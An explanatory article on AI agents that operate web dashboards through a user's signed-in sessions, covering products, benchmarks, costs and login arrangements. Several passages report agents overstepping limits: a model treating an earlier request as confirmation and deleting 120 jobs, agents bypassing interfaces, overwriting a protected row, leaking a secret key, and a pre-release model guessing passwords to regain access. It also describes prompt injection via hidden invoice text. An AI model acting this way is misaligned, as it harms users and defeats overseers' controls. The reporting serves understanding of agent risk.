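# AI agents that operate web dashboards in a user's accounts: how computer use works, what access it gives, and who has consented

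## What it means for an AI agent to operate a web dashboard

Computer use is an AI model's ability to operate software through its graphical interface. The model receives a screenshot or a text description of the screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes. A model that does this over many steps, towards a goal set by a person, is acting as an AI agent. People use such agents to operate web dashboards, the signed-in pages where customers of an online service view data and change settings. Accounting packages, advertising platforms and cloud-hosting companies all provide them. The agent works in the customer's account. It opens a list, types into a search box and presses "Save", and the service ordinarily treats each step as the customer's own.

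An office manager at a small company might ask an agent to reconcile the month's invoices in the company's accounting dashboard. To do this, the agent checks each invoice against the payments in the bank record, marks the pairs that match and lists the ones that don't. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for one such agent, lists reconciling invoices in accounting software alongside everyday tasks like tracking a package and finding a flight.

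The office manager's account also lets her change the company's bank details, add users and export the customer records, all from the same menus. She needs those powers for her job, and the agent has them too because it works through her account, even though its task doesn't require them. Suppliers write the invoices, so much of the text on the pages comes from outsiders. The accounting company built the dashboard for people to use and may never have agreed to let software operate it. What the office manager agreed to when she set the task, what the agent may approve for her along the way and what the accounting company has accepted are therefore separate matters, though consent to one is easily mistaken for consent to all three.

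### Connector, script and agent

Software could do the office manager's reconciliation in at least three ways, which differ in what they require from the accounting company and in what can go wrong.

A connector links the agent to the service through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the service publishes for other programs. For example, the agent could request all invoices dated November and get back the number, supplier, amount and date of each as labelled fields, without using a screen. The connector can use only the published commands that its maker has built in. If it has no command for changing bank details, the agent cannot change them through the connector, even if it misunderstands its task or is misled by something it reads.

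A fixed script repeats steps that somebody wrote down or recorded in advance, such as opening a page, pressing the button with a certain label, and copying the third column. Programmers have long used such scripts to test websites and to move data out of old systems. A script costs little to run and does the same thing every time, as long as the page doesn't change. When the accounting company moves the "Match" button or puts up a notice about new terms, the script halts or presses the wrong thing. But because a simple script copies the text of an invoice without interpreting it, nothing a supplier writes there can give it a new task.

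The agent that reads the screen looks at the current page, picks an action that serves the goal, carries it out and looks again, rather than following a fixed list of steps. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind one of the early products, credits this loop with letting the model handle errors and adapt to unexpected changes without a specially made interface. Such an agent can close a notice about new terms, find a button that has moved, and work out that "Acme Ltd" on an invoice and "ACME LIMITED" in a bank record are the same supplier. But because the agent acts on its interpretation of the page, the page's content can also influence what it does.

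These distinctions are less clear in actual products. Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models operate a user's browser, and an older version of its side panel has a record button. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the user performs the steps once and Claude learns to repeat them. This puts the feature somewhere between a script and an agent. Products can also combine connectors with screen use. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use a connected app, a browser or both within one task.

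Agents use the screen mostly because there is often no connector, even though a connector is tidier and confines the agent better. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* lists internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as the tools that do not connect directly to Claude. In its example, a user needs invoices from several vendor portals for a budget spreadsheet, so Claude opens the tabs, reads each invoice and fills in the sheet. A vendor is unlikely to build an interface for one customer's spreadsheet, and the customer probably won't pay a programmer to write a script for each vendor.

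The other reason to use the screen is that a service's published interface may not cover everything in its dashboard. An accounting company might let outside programs read and create invoices but allow bank payments to be matched only on the screen. A connector could then fetch the office manager's invoices but not do the matching she wanted. The screen offers every function she can use by hand in her account.

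Developers treat operating the screen as a second choice. OpenAI, for example, advises users to prefer a connected app or plugin (its word for an add-on that, among other things, links ChatGPT to outside services) whenever one supports the task directly. The advice is sound, but it helps least with the obscure portals that people want computer use for. An agent that works through the screen can also start without the accounting company doing anything or even knowing, which is convenient but calls for some caution.

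### Five terms from web security

Several ideas about how browsers and accounts work recur in any discussion of these agents.

When the office manager signs in, the accounting service's server sends her browser a **session cookie**, a small piece of data that typically holds a long random identifier. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request to that service, and if the server finds the identifier in its records, it treats the request as hers. This signed-in state is called a session. Some services require the password again before a sensitive change, but for ordinary requests the cookie is the only proof of identity, so a copy may work equally well for someone else. For this reason, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a help page for people who used the company's withdrawn browser, warns them not to share cookie or session files with other people.

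An **origin** is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port number that browsers use to tell one site from another. Two pages have the same origin only if all three match. The accounting dashboard and the same company's customer forum have different origins if their host names differ.

The **same-origin policy** is the browser rule that stops a script from one origin reading the pages of another. It lets the office manager keep her accounts open in one tab and a dubious website in the next without the site's code being able to read her invoices. The rule applies to scripts inside web pages. An agent that looks at one tab and then types into another is doing what a person at the keyboard does, which the rule was never meant to prevent.

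An **OAuth grant** lets one application use a person's account at another service without the password. The application sends the user to the service, which shows a consent screen listing the requested permissions, called scopes. A scope might allow the application to read invoices but not edit them. If the user approves, the service issues the application a token that works only for those scopes, and she can usually revoke it later without changing her password. Many connectors use OAuth grants. A session has no such list of scopes, so a request that carries the office manager's cookie can ordinarily do whatever her role in the account permits, and an agent in her session starts with all of those permissions.

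**Prompt injection** means placing text or images where an agent will read them, to make it follow someone other than its user. For example, a supplier's invoice might include a line in tiny grey type telling whoever processes it to replace the bank details on file. A person would see this as odd or as a crude fraud, but a model receives the invoice as part of the same input as the user's request and may act on the line. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, published alongside the company's first computer use release, already listed prompt injection as a concern, because a model that interprets screenshots from a computer on the internet may meet hostile content there.

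### From the first beta to the products of 2026

That release came on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic opened computer use as a public beta to developers building on its models. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes the feature as experimental and at times error-prone, and encourages developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Asana, DoorDash, Replit and a few other firms were already trying it on tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps. The change of approach mattered more than the early performance. Developers had until then built special tools to suit the model, but Anthropic said the model could now use existing software as a person would.

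OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for American subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI said the model would decline banking transactions and would require the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which had its own virtual computer (a machine simulated in software). VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that the agent could log into the user's accounts from that computer.

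Other products of 2025 put the agent inside the user's everyday browser. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Comet browser in July, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas for the Mac on 21 October. In Atlas, ChatGPT could open tabs and click in the browser where the user was already signed in to her email, shopping accounts and employer's systems. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI described a logged-out mode for users who did not want this, and warned that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from signed-in sites.

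On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would wind down its Atlas browser, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the day it would stop working. By OpenAI's own dates, Atlas lasted about nine and a half months, not the 20 that the security trade publication SC Media reported that month. Twenty months would put its launch in December 2024, before even Operator had appeared.

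OpenAI replaced Atlas with ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks across a user's apps and files, which it launched on the day it announced the end of Atlas. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the agent can work through plugins for connected services, a browser inside the desktop app, and computer use on the user's own machine. It can also run on a schedule. For example, OpenAI suggests having it check websites and dashboards each morning and send a report.

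ChatGPT Work also has a cloud browser, which the agent operates and which runs on the developer's computers. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates its ability to sign in to websites to 25 August 2026. A task can continue after the user closes her laptop, but it pauses when it needs her input or confirmation. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had the agent collect and analyse data from the dashboard of Apple's affiliate programme. It did so after the reviewer took over to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. The reviewer liked the idea of the feature more than its execution.

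Anthropic offers both arrangements that earlier products tried, the user's own browser and a separate one. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, with her existing logins. By August 2026 its side panel had become a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer, multi-step work, so a task started in a browser tab can continue on a phone. Cowork has since gained its own browser in the desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* recommends this browser for handing over an entire web task, such as pulling numbers from a dashboard or working through a portal that has no connector, and the Chrome extension for pages the user already has open.

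Google's Gemini app for the Mac gained computer use on 19 November 2026, for paying subscribers in the United States. Bloomberg's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026) noted that other popular assistants already had the feature. Gemini works in a background window while the user keeps control of her own cursor. One use described in Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* is gathering figures and screenshots from live dashboards in several regions for a slide presentation.

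Personal agents, which take on ongoing responsibilities where earlier products handled single tasks, also arrived in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. According to the company's announcement, it can open a browser and fill out forms (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud and keeps working while its user is away. Users choose which apps it connects to, including email, payment and health apps. According to *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Meta postponed an April release to make Muse more secure, but employees who tested it were still reporting serious security flaws in the week of the launch.

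OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, debuted at the company's developer event in September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, and reached subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in early December. A dot has a cloud computer on which it can sign in to websites with the user's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports that the company's directory has more than 10,000 plugins. For websites without a plugin, OpenAI is working with website providers so that dots can use the sites through their cloud computers.

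## How the agent reads a page and acts on it

The agent repeatedly looks at the page, acts and looks again, whether the browser runs on the office manager's laptop or on a developer's servers. Many of these agents' mistakes come from what happens between looks, or from details they lose over hundreds of repetitions.

### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot move a mouse, so developers connect it to the browser through a program called a harness. At the start of each turn, the harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the material the model uses to produce its next output. The context already holds the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a record of earlier turns. The model may reason in text before acting, as the one behind OpenAI's Operator did about current and past screenshots. It then names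 an action in a fixed format, such as a left click at a certain point. The harness performs the click, gives the page a moment to respond and takes another screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

The agent receives nothing from the page between screenshots. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which tested agents on long computer tasks, inserted a three-second pause after every action, and the model's reasoning adds to the delay. The model misses any message that appears and fades within that time. Jackson (2024) reported this weakness in Anthropic's first release in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*, and it applies to any agent that works from still images.

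Some harnesses save time by letting the model issue several actions in one turn. In XLANG Lab's tests with this setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made an average of 482 tool calls per task over 103 turns. The drawback is that the model may choose the last action in a batch based on a screenshot taken before the first.

A long task produces more screenshots than fit comfortably in the model's context, so harnesses commonly drop or summarise the old ones. An amount that the agent read in turn 12 may then be available in turn 200 only if the model wrote it down correctly in its own text.

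### Screenshot, page code and accessibility tree

A screenshot shows roughly what the office manager would see, including charts, colours, a greyed-out button and a warning in red. Screenshots work for any software that displays on a screen, but they leave out the rows further down the page, the contents of closed menus and the address behind a link. The model also has to read every figure from pixels, and in small type it can misread 1,250.00 as 1,260.00.

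The page's code gives the agent exact text. The browser keeps a structured version of the code, the document object model (DOM), which lists every element on the page and usually includes rows the user would have to scroll to see. But the code is long and mostly concerns styling. It also contains elements users never see, and it doesn't readily show which element covers another. If the service draws a chart as an image, the code may contain none of the chart's numbers.

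Browsers also build an accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. The tree reduces each element to a role, a name and a state, such as "button, Save, disabled". This compact format is easy for a model to use, but its quality depends on how carefully the developers built the dashboard. A button that shows only a pencil icon, for example, may have no name in the tree. The tree also omits colour and layout.

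Developers mix these inputs, though OpenAI's first computer-use model worked from pixels alone. On OSWorld, a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically scored tasks) for desktop agents, the agent receives screenshots and, optionally, accessibility trees, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). Combining inputs lets the agent check one against another, but uses more of its context. It also gives an outsider more places to put text, since words that are invisible on the screen may be legible in the code.

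### From "the Save button" to a click

An agent usually acts by moving the pointer, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations or waiting. Agents in a browser can often open an address or switch tabs directly, and those on a full desktop may be able to run terminal commands. XLANG Lab counted its test agents' actions and found that 27.4% were clicks, 24.7% were terminal commands, and key combinations and waiting made up about 14% each.

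To press "Save", the agent must identify the button in a form the harness can act on, a step researchers call grounding. If the model works from a screenshot, it outputs a coordinate, such as 1184 pixels from the left and 642 from the top. The harness may have shrunk the screenshot first to save computation. If it reduced a screen 1920 pixels wide to 1280, it must multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5 before it clicks, or the click will land well above and to the left of the button.

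With page code or an accessibility tree, the harness can number the elements and the model can answer "click element 47". The harness then looks up where element 47 is, so the model doesn't have to estimate a position. The click can still land on the wrong element if the page has two buttons named "Save", or if the dashboard redraws itself and the number 47 then refers to something else.

An agent can therefore identify the right control and still click in the wrong place. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites the example of AppAgent, an earlier smartphone agent that identified the correct target but failed because of a small spatial error. In a dense table with "Match", "Edit" and "Delete" side by side on every row, an error of a few pixels can turn a harmless click into a damaging one.

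### Six turns in the accounting dashboard

Suppose the office manager has opened the dashboard and asked the agent to reconcile November's invoices. The first screenshot shows the home page, with "Invoices" in a menu on the left, and the agent clicks it. The second shows the list of invoices behind a notice about new terms, with an "Accept" button and a small cross. The agent clicks the cross because accepting terms for the company isn't part of reconciling invoices.

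In the third turn, the agent opens invoice 1041, from Acme Ltd, for 1,250.00. It writes the supplier, date and amount into its own text, because the invoice will be off the screen when it needs them. In the fourth turn it clicks "Bank" in the menu, and in the fifth it types 1250.00 into the search box. Two payments come up, one to ACME LIMITED on 14 November and one to the company's landlord on the 1st. The agent clicks "Match" on the ACME LIMITED row.

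The next screenshot shows a spinning wheel, so the agent can't yet tell whether the match has gone through or will return an error. It should wait, look again and move on only when the row shows "Matched". If it starts on invoice 1042 too soon, it may later report both invoices as done without having confirmed the first. At six turns per invoice, a month with 40 invoices takes 240 turns, and the agent can misread a figure or miss a button on any of them.

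### What agents can do on the benchmarks

The OSWorld test has 369 tasks. Each has a written instruction, a saved state of a virtual machine and a script that inspects the machine afterwards to see whether the agent succeeded. In October 2024 Anthropic's first computer-use model completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots, as Jackson reported. OpenAI's model reached 38.1% in January 2025, while people scored 72.4%. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, according to figures that R&D World (2026) took from Anthropic's documentation.

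The models passed the human score in under two years. But the tasks are short. A person takes a median of about two minutes to finish one, and few involve more than one or two applications. An office manager who spends an afternoon on reconciliation would want to know how the models do on longer tasks.

Few tests include anything like her dashboard. WebArena, an older benchmark, has working copies of several kinds of website, including the content management system where staff sign in to run an online store. In January 2025, OpenAI's model completed 58.1% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 78.2% for people. The same model scored 87% on WebVoyager, which uses mostly simpler tasks on live public sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. A high score on public pages evidently didn't mean the model would do as well on more complex sites.

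OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, comes closer to office work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The team built 31 websites for the tasks, including a bank, an email service, a team chat and business portals. In one task, the agent files an expense claim through an outdated reimbursement portal. It must follow a written policy, find receipts in the email account, check them against bank charges and recover an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change the claim. When the evidence is incomplete, the agent is supposed to ask a simulated user instead of guessing.

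XLANG Lab hosts these sites itself so that their layout doesn't change and no anti-bot check interrupts a run. This makes results comparable, but it removes two obstacles that an agent faces in real accounting software.

### Partial and strict scores

The scoring changed along with the tasks. On OSWorld 2.0 a script checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, so each task gets a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a method for letting agents learn from their own exploration, sets out the two ways of combining the scores of N tasks:

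- partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- strict score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

The partial score gives credit for unfinished work, while the strict score counts only tasks that the agent got entirely right. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each one. Its partial score would average 95%, but its chance of passing all 27 would be 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. Real checkpoints are neither independent nor equally weighted, but the example shows why the strict score is so much lower than the partial score.

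Whether the partial-credit score or the strict score matters more depends on the work. If the agent matches 39 of 40 invoices correctly and pairs the last with the wrong payment, it scores 97.5% with partial credit and zero on the strict measure. The agent has still saved the office manager most of an afternoon if she can tell which match is wrong, but if she can't, she has to check all 40.

In the first tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. Newer models score far higher. Anthropic reports a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 in its system card, the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. The latest figures are on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which compares models on an updated version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, by partial score only. Steel.dev keeps a public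 leaderboard of competing models on the earlier version and records who ran each test and under what conditions.

| Model | Test | Figures from | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2.0, June release | XLANG Lab | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June release | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 2.0, August release | Steel.dev | 66.9% | 32.0% |
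| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, August release with fixes | Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release with fixes | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic | 79.5% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic | 81.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic | 87.2% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic | 89.3% | not given |

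Only rows with the same test conditions can be compared closely. The August release changed tasks and grading, and Anthropic made further fixes before its own run. Some developers report only the offline set, which had 82 of the 108 tasks in version 2.0. One task that fails to start, as happened in *RSIAgent*'s experiments, can lower a model's score on that set by 1.2 percentage points. Results can also depend on who runs the test. Snorkel AI, a company that helped to build the benchmark, ran Claude Opus 5 and got scores of 68.3% partial and 31.4% strict, well below Anthropic's figures for the same model.

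A model with a partial score of 89.3% could have fully completed anywhere from none to 89.3% of its tasks, so the score doesn't measure the chance that a long job will be done correctly. The newest models' full completion rate is still unknown. Fable 5.1 fully completed about two tasks in five, and Fable 5.2 probably completes more.

Better clicking alone would not close the gap. In the June tests, XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual actions well but failed because they dropped constraints in the instructions, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. A test without screens supports this reading, since agents had trouble keeping track of office tasks even through a connector. AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, gives agents published commands for 47 simulated business applications, so they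 never have to find a button. The best score in Anthropic's comparison was still only 53.9%, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

### What a task costs

Developers charge by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, and screenshots count as tokens too, so an agent that looks at the screen hundreds of times can be expensive to run. Browser Use, which makes open-source software for connecting models to browsers, tested Claude Fable 5 on 100 tasks on live websites. According to its report, *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, the model passed 80 of them. The full run cost $580.87, or $5.81 per attempt and $7.26 per success, and tasks took just under seven minutes on average. Of the 20 failures, four reached a 30-minute limit and 16 ended in a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 12 points lower but cost far less.

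Longer work costs more. In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $25.50. Dividing each model's total cost by the number of tasks it fully completed gives roughly $350 per completed task for Claude Opus 4.8 and $196 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, a company may save nothing compared with paying a person for the hour and a half of work.

Costs have since fallen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5, from July 2026, beat Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0 at just over a third of the cost. According to Steel.dev, Simular AI, another company that worked on the benchmark, reported that its own agent cost $15.70 per task and fully completed 28.25% of tasks. That is about $56 per completed task, not counting the time someone spends checking which tasks were completed.

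### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and the 240-turn invoice job about 9% of the time. To complete a 50-step task 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.8% of steps right.

An agent succeeds considerably more often if it checks the result of each step and tries again when, for example, a row isn't yet marked "Matched". If it notices a share d of its errors and can undo and retry a step once, each step ends well with probability p + (1 − p) × d × p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Noticing four errors in five raises the success rate per step from 99% to about 99.8%. Fifty steps then succeed about 90% of the time, and 240 steps about 61%, even though the agent's clicks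 are no more accurate than before.

This calculation assumes that the agent can see its errors, that it can reverse them, and that a second try is independent of the first. None of these assumptions is reliable. If the model misreads 1,250.00 as 1,260.00, it may well misread it again, and nothing on the page will look wrong. XLANG Lab found that the models it studied in June 2026 spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Agents sometimes noticed a problem but carried on with their plan. Raising the limit from 150 to 500 steps barely changed the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed.

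The models did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Errors that compound over many steps would produce this pattern, but long tasks also tend to contain harder steps.

Running the whole task again helps less than it would if failures were random. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from Toolathlon, a test in which agents use software tools instead of a screen. The model succeeded in 80.6% of single attempts. If its failures were spread evenly and at random, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 99% of tasks, and all three times on 52%. The actual figures were 87.0% and 73.1%. The model succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on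 others, so a user who has watched it do one job well three times has learned more about that job than about the next.

OpenAI's early trials had similar results. In January 2025, its agent created a shopping list in a to-do application in all ten attempts, but found a suitable house on a property site in only three of ten. It succeeded in a search for a concert hall three times in ten with an ordinary request, and eight times in ten when the request spelled out the hours and suggested looking in the filters. For a dashboard task, adding a sentence about where to find the right menu may be the easiest way to improve the agent's success rate.

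### Mistakes without an attacker

Some mistakes begin when the agent misreads the screen. Browser Use found that Fable 5's failures often came from extracting the wrong fact or choosing the wrong entity, and that some of the wrong answers looked plausible. An agent could make the same kind of error in an accounting dashboard by confusing two suppliers with similar names or mistaking a credit note for an invoice. The office manager would then see a tidy list of matches and have no particular reason to doubt the wrong one.

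Other errors happen because the page changes after the agent has looked. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a hotel booking page has a moving pop-up. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot and clicks there, but the pop-up has already moved. People close such windows easily. Of the tasks that people can finish within half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents, and XLANG Lab traces much of the difference to timing and visual checks of this kind. A similar error could happen in a bank record if a new payment arrives and moves every row down by one, so that the click meant for Acme's payment lands on the landlord's.

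Information can also go out of date. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is working on another request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors again. Agents tended to treat the messages as background and carry on from what they had read first, so they could click accurately and still approve the wrong order.

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether someone can undo it. The office manager can unmatch an invoice in a few seconds, but she may never recover a payment to the wrong account or a permanently deleted record. Retrying, which greatly improved the success rate above, can't fix these mistakes, and this is the main argument for having the agent ask before such actions. This safeguard only works if the agent actually waits for confirmation. In a simulated session that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 5 had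 been told to clean up a batch of computing jobs, then received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, concluded that the earlier request already counted as confirmation, and deleted all 120 jobs.

### Overreach in pursuit of the task

The model understood the restriction but reasoned its way past it and deleted the jobs to finish the task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such cases from ordinary mistakes. If an agent means to press "Save" and hits "Delete", a more accurate model will solve the problem. But if it deliberately takes a harmful step because it has misunderstood what the user would accept, greater accuracy only makes it carry out that step more competently.

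To find such cases, the researchers took harmless OSWorld tasks and had language models propose a harm that might occur in each, along with a small change of wording that would make it more likely. An agent attempted the reworded task, and the system revised the wording based on the result, keeping the request realistic and free of malice. In one example, the user wants an account with limited privileges on a server, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole machine, which weakens the security of every account on it.

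The search began with 361 reworded tasks. Against Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025, it produced harm in up to 72.5% of tasks involving the operating system and 60.8% of those spanning several applications. People confirmed that 117 of the wordings caused harm, and these also led to harmful behavior in other companies' agents. The system kept adjusting each request until something went wrong, so these percentages don't estimate everyday risk. The results do show that an honest user can cause serious harm through an unlucky choice of words, with no attacker involved.

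XLANG Lab looked for overreach, without trying to provoke it, in 216 runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted the same 108 tasks once. In about 33% of runs the agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from an application's internal state. One agent pushed a project to a code-hosting site with a secret key that someone had left in a file. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio when 398 megabytes of disk space remained.

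Bypassing the interface is often just efficient, and on a test machine it may do no harm. But a dashboard's forms contain deliberate checks, such as a warning about a duplicate payment or a field that only certain staff may edit. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below. A third of runs is too many to dismiss, though both models are now several generations old.

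Newer models seem to do better in some respects. In about 3,200 simulated sessions per model, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 took reckless actions significantly less often than Opus 4.8, but ignored explicit constraints about as often. Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of the model and some of its test runs, and found attempts to get around security filters, network restrictions or access controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In all of these attempts, the model was trying to complete the user's task.

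In one of those attempts, a pre-release version of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service it was using during an evaluation. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. Nobody had planted an instruction or asked it to break in. Sessions in ordinary dashboards expire all the time, so an agent halfway through processing invoices may well face a login page too.

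## How the agent gets into an account and what it can then reach

Someone has to supply a password before an agent can get into an account, unless the agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in. Products handle this in four main ways. An extension such as Claude in Chrome uses the sessions open in the user's browser. A cloud browser such as ChatGPT's has its own sessions. An agent that controls the whole desktop can use any program the user lets it open. A company can also store credentials for an agent so that it can sign in with nobody present, as in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents.

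| Arrangement | Who holds the password | Where the session lives | How long it lasts | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's browser | The user or her password manager | Her own browser | As long as the service allows | Sign out of the service, or withdraw the agent's permission for the site |
| Cloud browser (ChatGPT) | The user, who types it into a form | A computer that OpenAI runs | Until it expires or the user clears it | Clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings |
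| Whole desktop | The user | The programs on her computer | Varies by program | Sign out in each program, or block the agent from it |
| Company agent (Copilot Studio) | The company, in Microsoft's storage or its own vault | The machine where the agent works | The agent can renew it while the stored password works | Delete the credential or change the password, and sign out |

### The user's own browser

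An extension often needs no password. If the office manager signed in to the accounting dashboard this morning, the agent can work there in her session. It can do the same in her email, bank and payroll service if she is signed in to those too. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a security study of browser agents, defines the session as covering every site where the user is signed in. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's equivalent feature, auto browse, also starts with access to all of those sites.

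The office manager can cut off the agent without signing out herself. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains how to revoke Claude's standing permission for a site in the extension's settings, which leaves her own session open. Signing out of the dashboard ends the session for both of them. With Gemini, signing out may not be enough, because Google Password Manager can sign Gemini in again if she has given permission. She can remove that permission by deleting the site from a list in the password manager's settings.

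### A browser of the agent's own

*Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web agent security, distinguishes between browser extensions, agents that open a clean browser on the user's machine, and agents that work in an isolated remote browser. A clean browser has no cookies, so the agent can't reach any of the user's accounts. This is the safest starting point but also the least useful, so developers have added ways to give the agent access to those accounts.

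The browser built into Claude Cowork offers to import cookies from the user's existing browser. When Anthropic launched it in August 2026, the company said the import would leave out banking, email and single sign-on sites (where one login opens many services) unless the user chose to include them. According to Anthropic's later instructions, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site in the list starts selected, with the sensitive ones labeled and listed first. A user who accepts the default selection now imports her banking and email cookies too.

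An imported cookie is a copy, so the same session exists in two browsers, and clearing one browser's cookies leaves the other signed in. Claude can also keep using logins from the built-in browser in later Cowork sessions on that computer. Anthropic tells administrators that if they turn cookie import off, cookies that staff have already imported stay until they expire or each user clears them.

A task can also move from one browser to another partway through. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app keeps its own logins, but ChatGPT may suggest switching to an extension in Chrome when the user is already signed in there, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Google's Gemini Spark agent may move from the user's own browser to a remote one if she closes her laptop. In the remote browser, it stops at any login page until she takes over.

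### Whole desktops and stored credentials

In Claude Cowork, Claude operates the user's computer through the screen only when it can't do the task through a connector or a browser. It can then work in desktop programs that are already signed in, such as an email client. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that there is no sandbox (a barrier that confines the agent) between Claude and the applications. Claude asks before it uses each program, and Anthropic blocks some, including trading platforms, by default. But if Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

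Copilot Studio is meant for unattended work. Its computer use feature became generally available on 13 May 2026, according to Digital Applied's *Computer-Use Agents Hit GA* (2026). The person who builds the agent stores a username and password for a web domain, and the agent enters them whenever a login prompt for that domain appears. Microsoft describes an agent that signs in to a vendor portal and a desktop business system every night. Several agents can share one stored credential.

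When a session expires, such an agent can sign in again. To shut it out, the company has to remove the credential or change the password at the service, and also end any session still open on the machine. In the preview version, the agent ran by default under its maker's login for the machine, and Microsoft warned that anyone who used a shared agent could act with the maker's access there. If the office manager built an invoice agent and shared it with a trainee, the trainee might reach programs and files on that machine that her own login wouldn't open. The alternative setting makes each person use their own credentials.

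### Signing in to ChatGPT's cloud browser

Until shortly before OpenAI added sign-in to its cloud browser in August 2026, the company's documentation said that the browser would not accept credentials or sign in anywhere, as Notebookcheck reports. If the office manager asks ChatGPT to reconcile her invoices there, the procedure that OpenAI describes goes as follows:

1. ChatGPT reaches the accounting company's login page and pauses.
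2. A separate review model checks the sign-in request, and the place where her details would go, for signs of phishing (a fake page that collects passwords).
3. ChatGPT shows her the site's address and a preview of the form. She can also inspect the live page.
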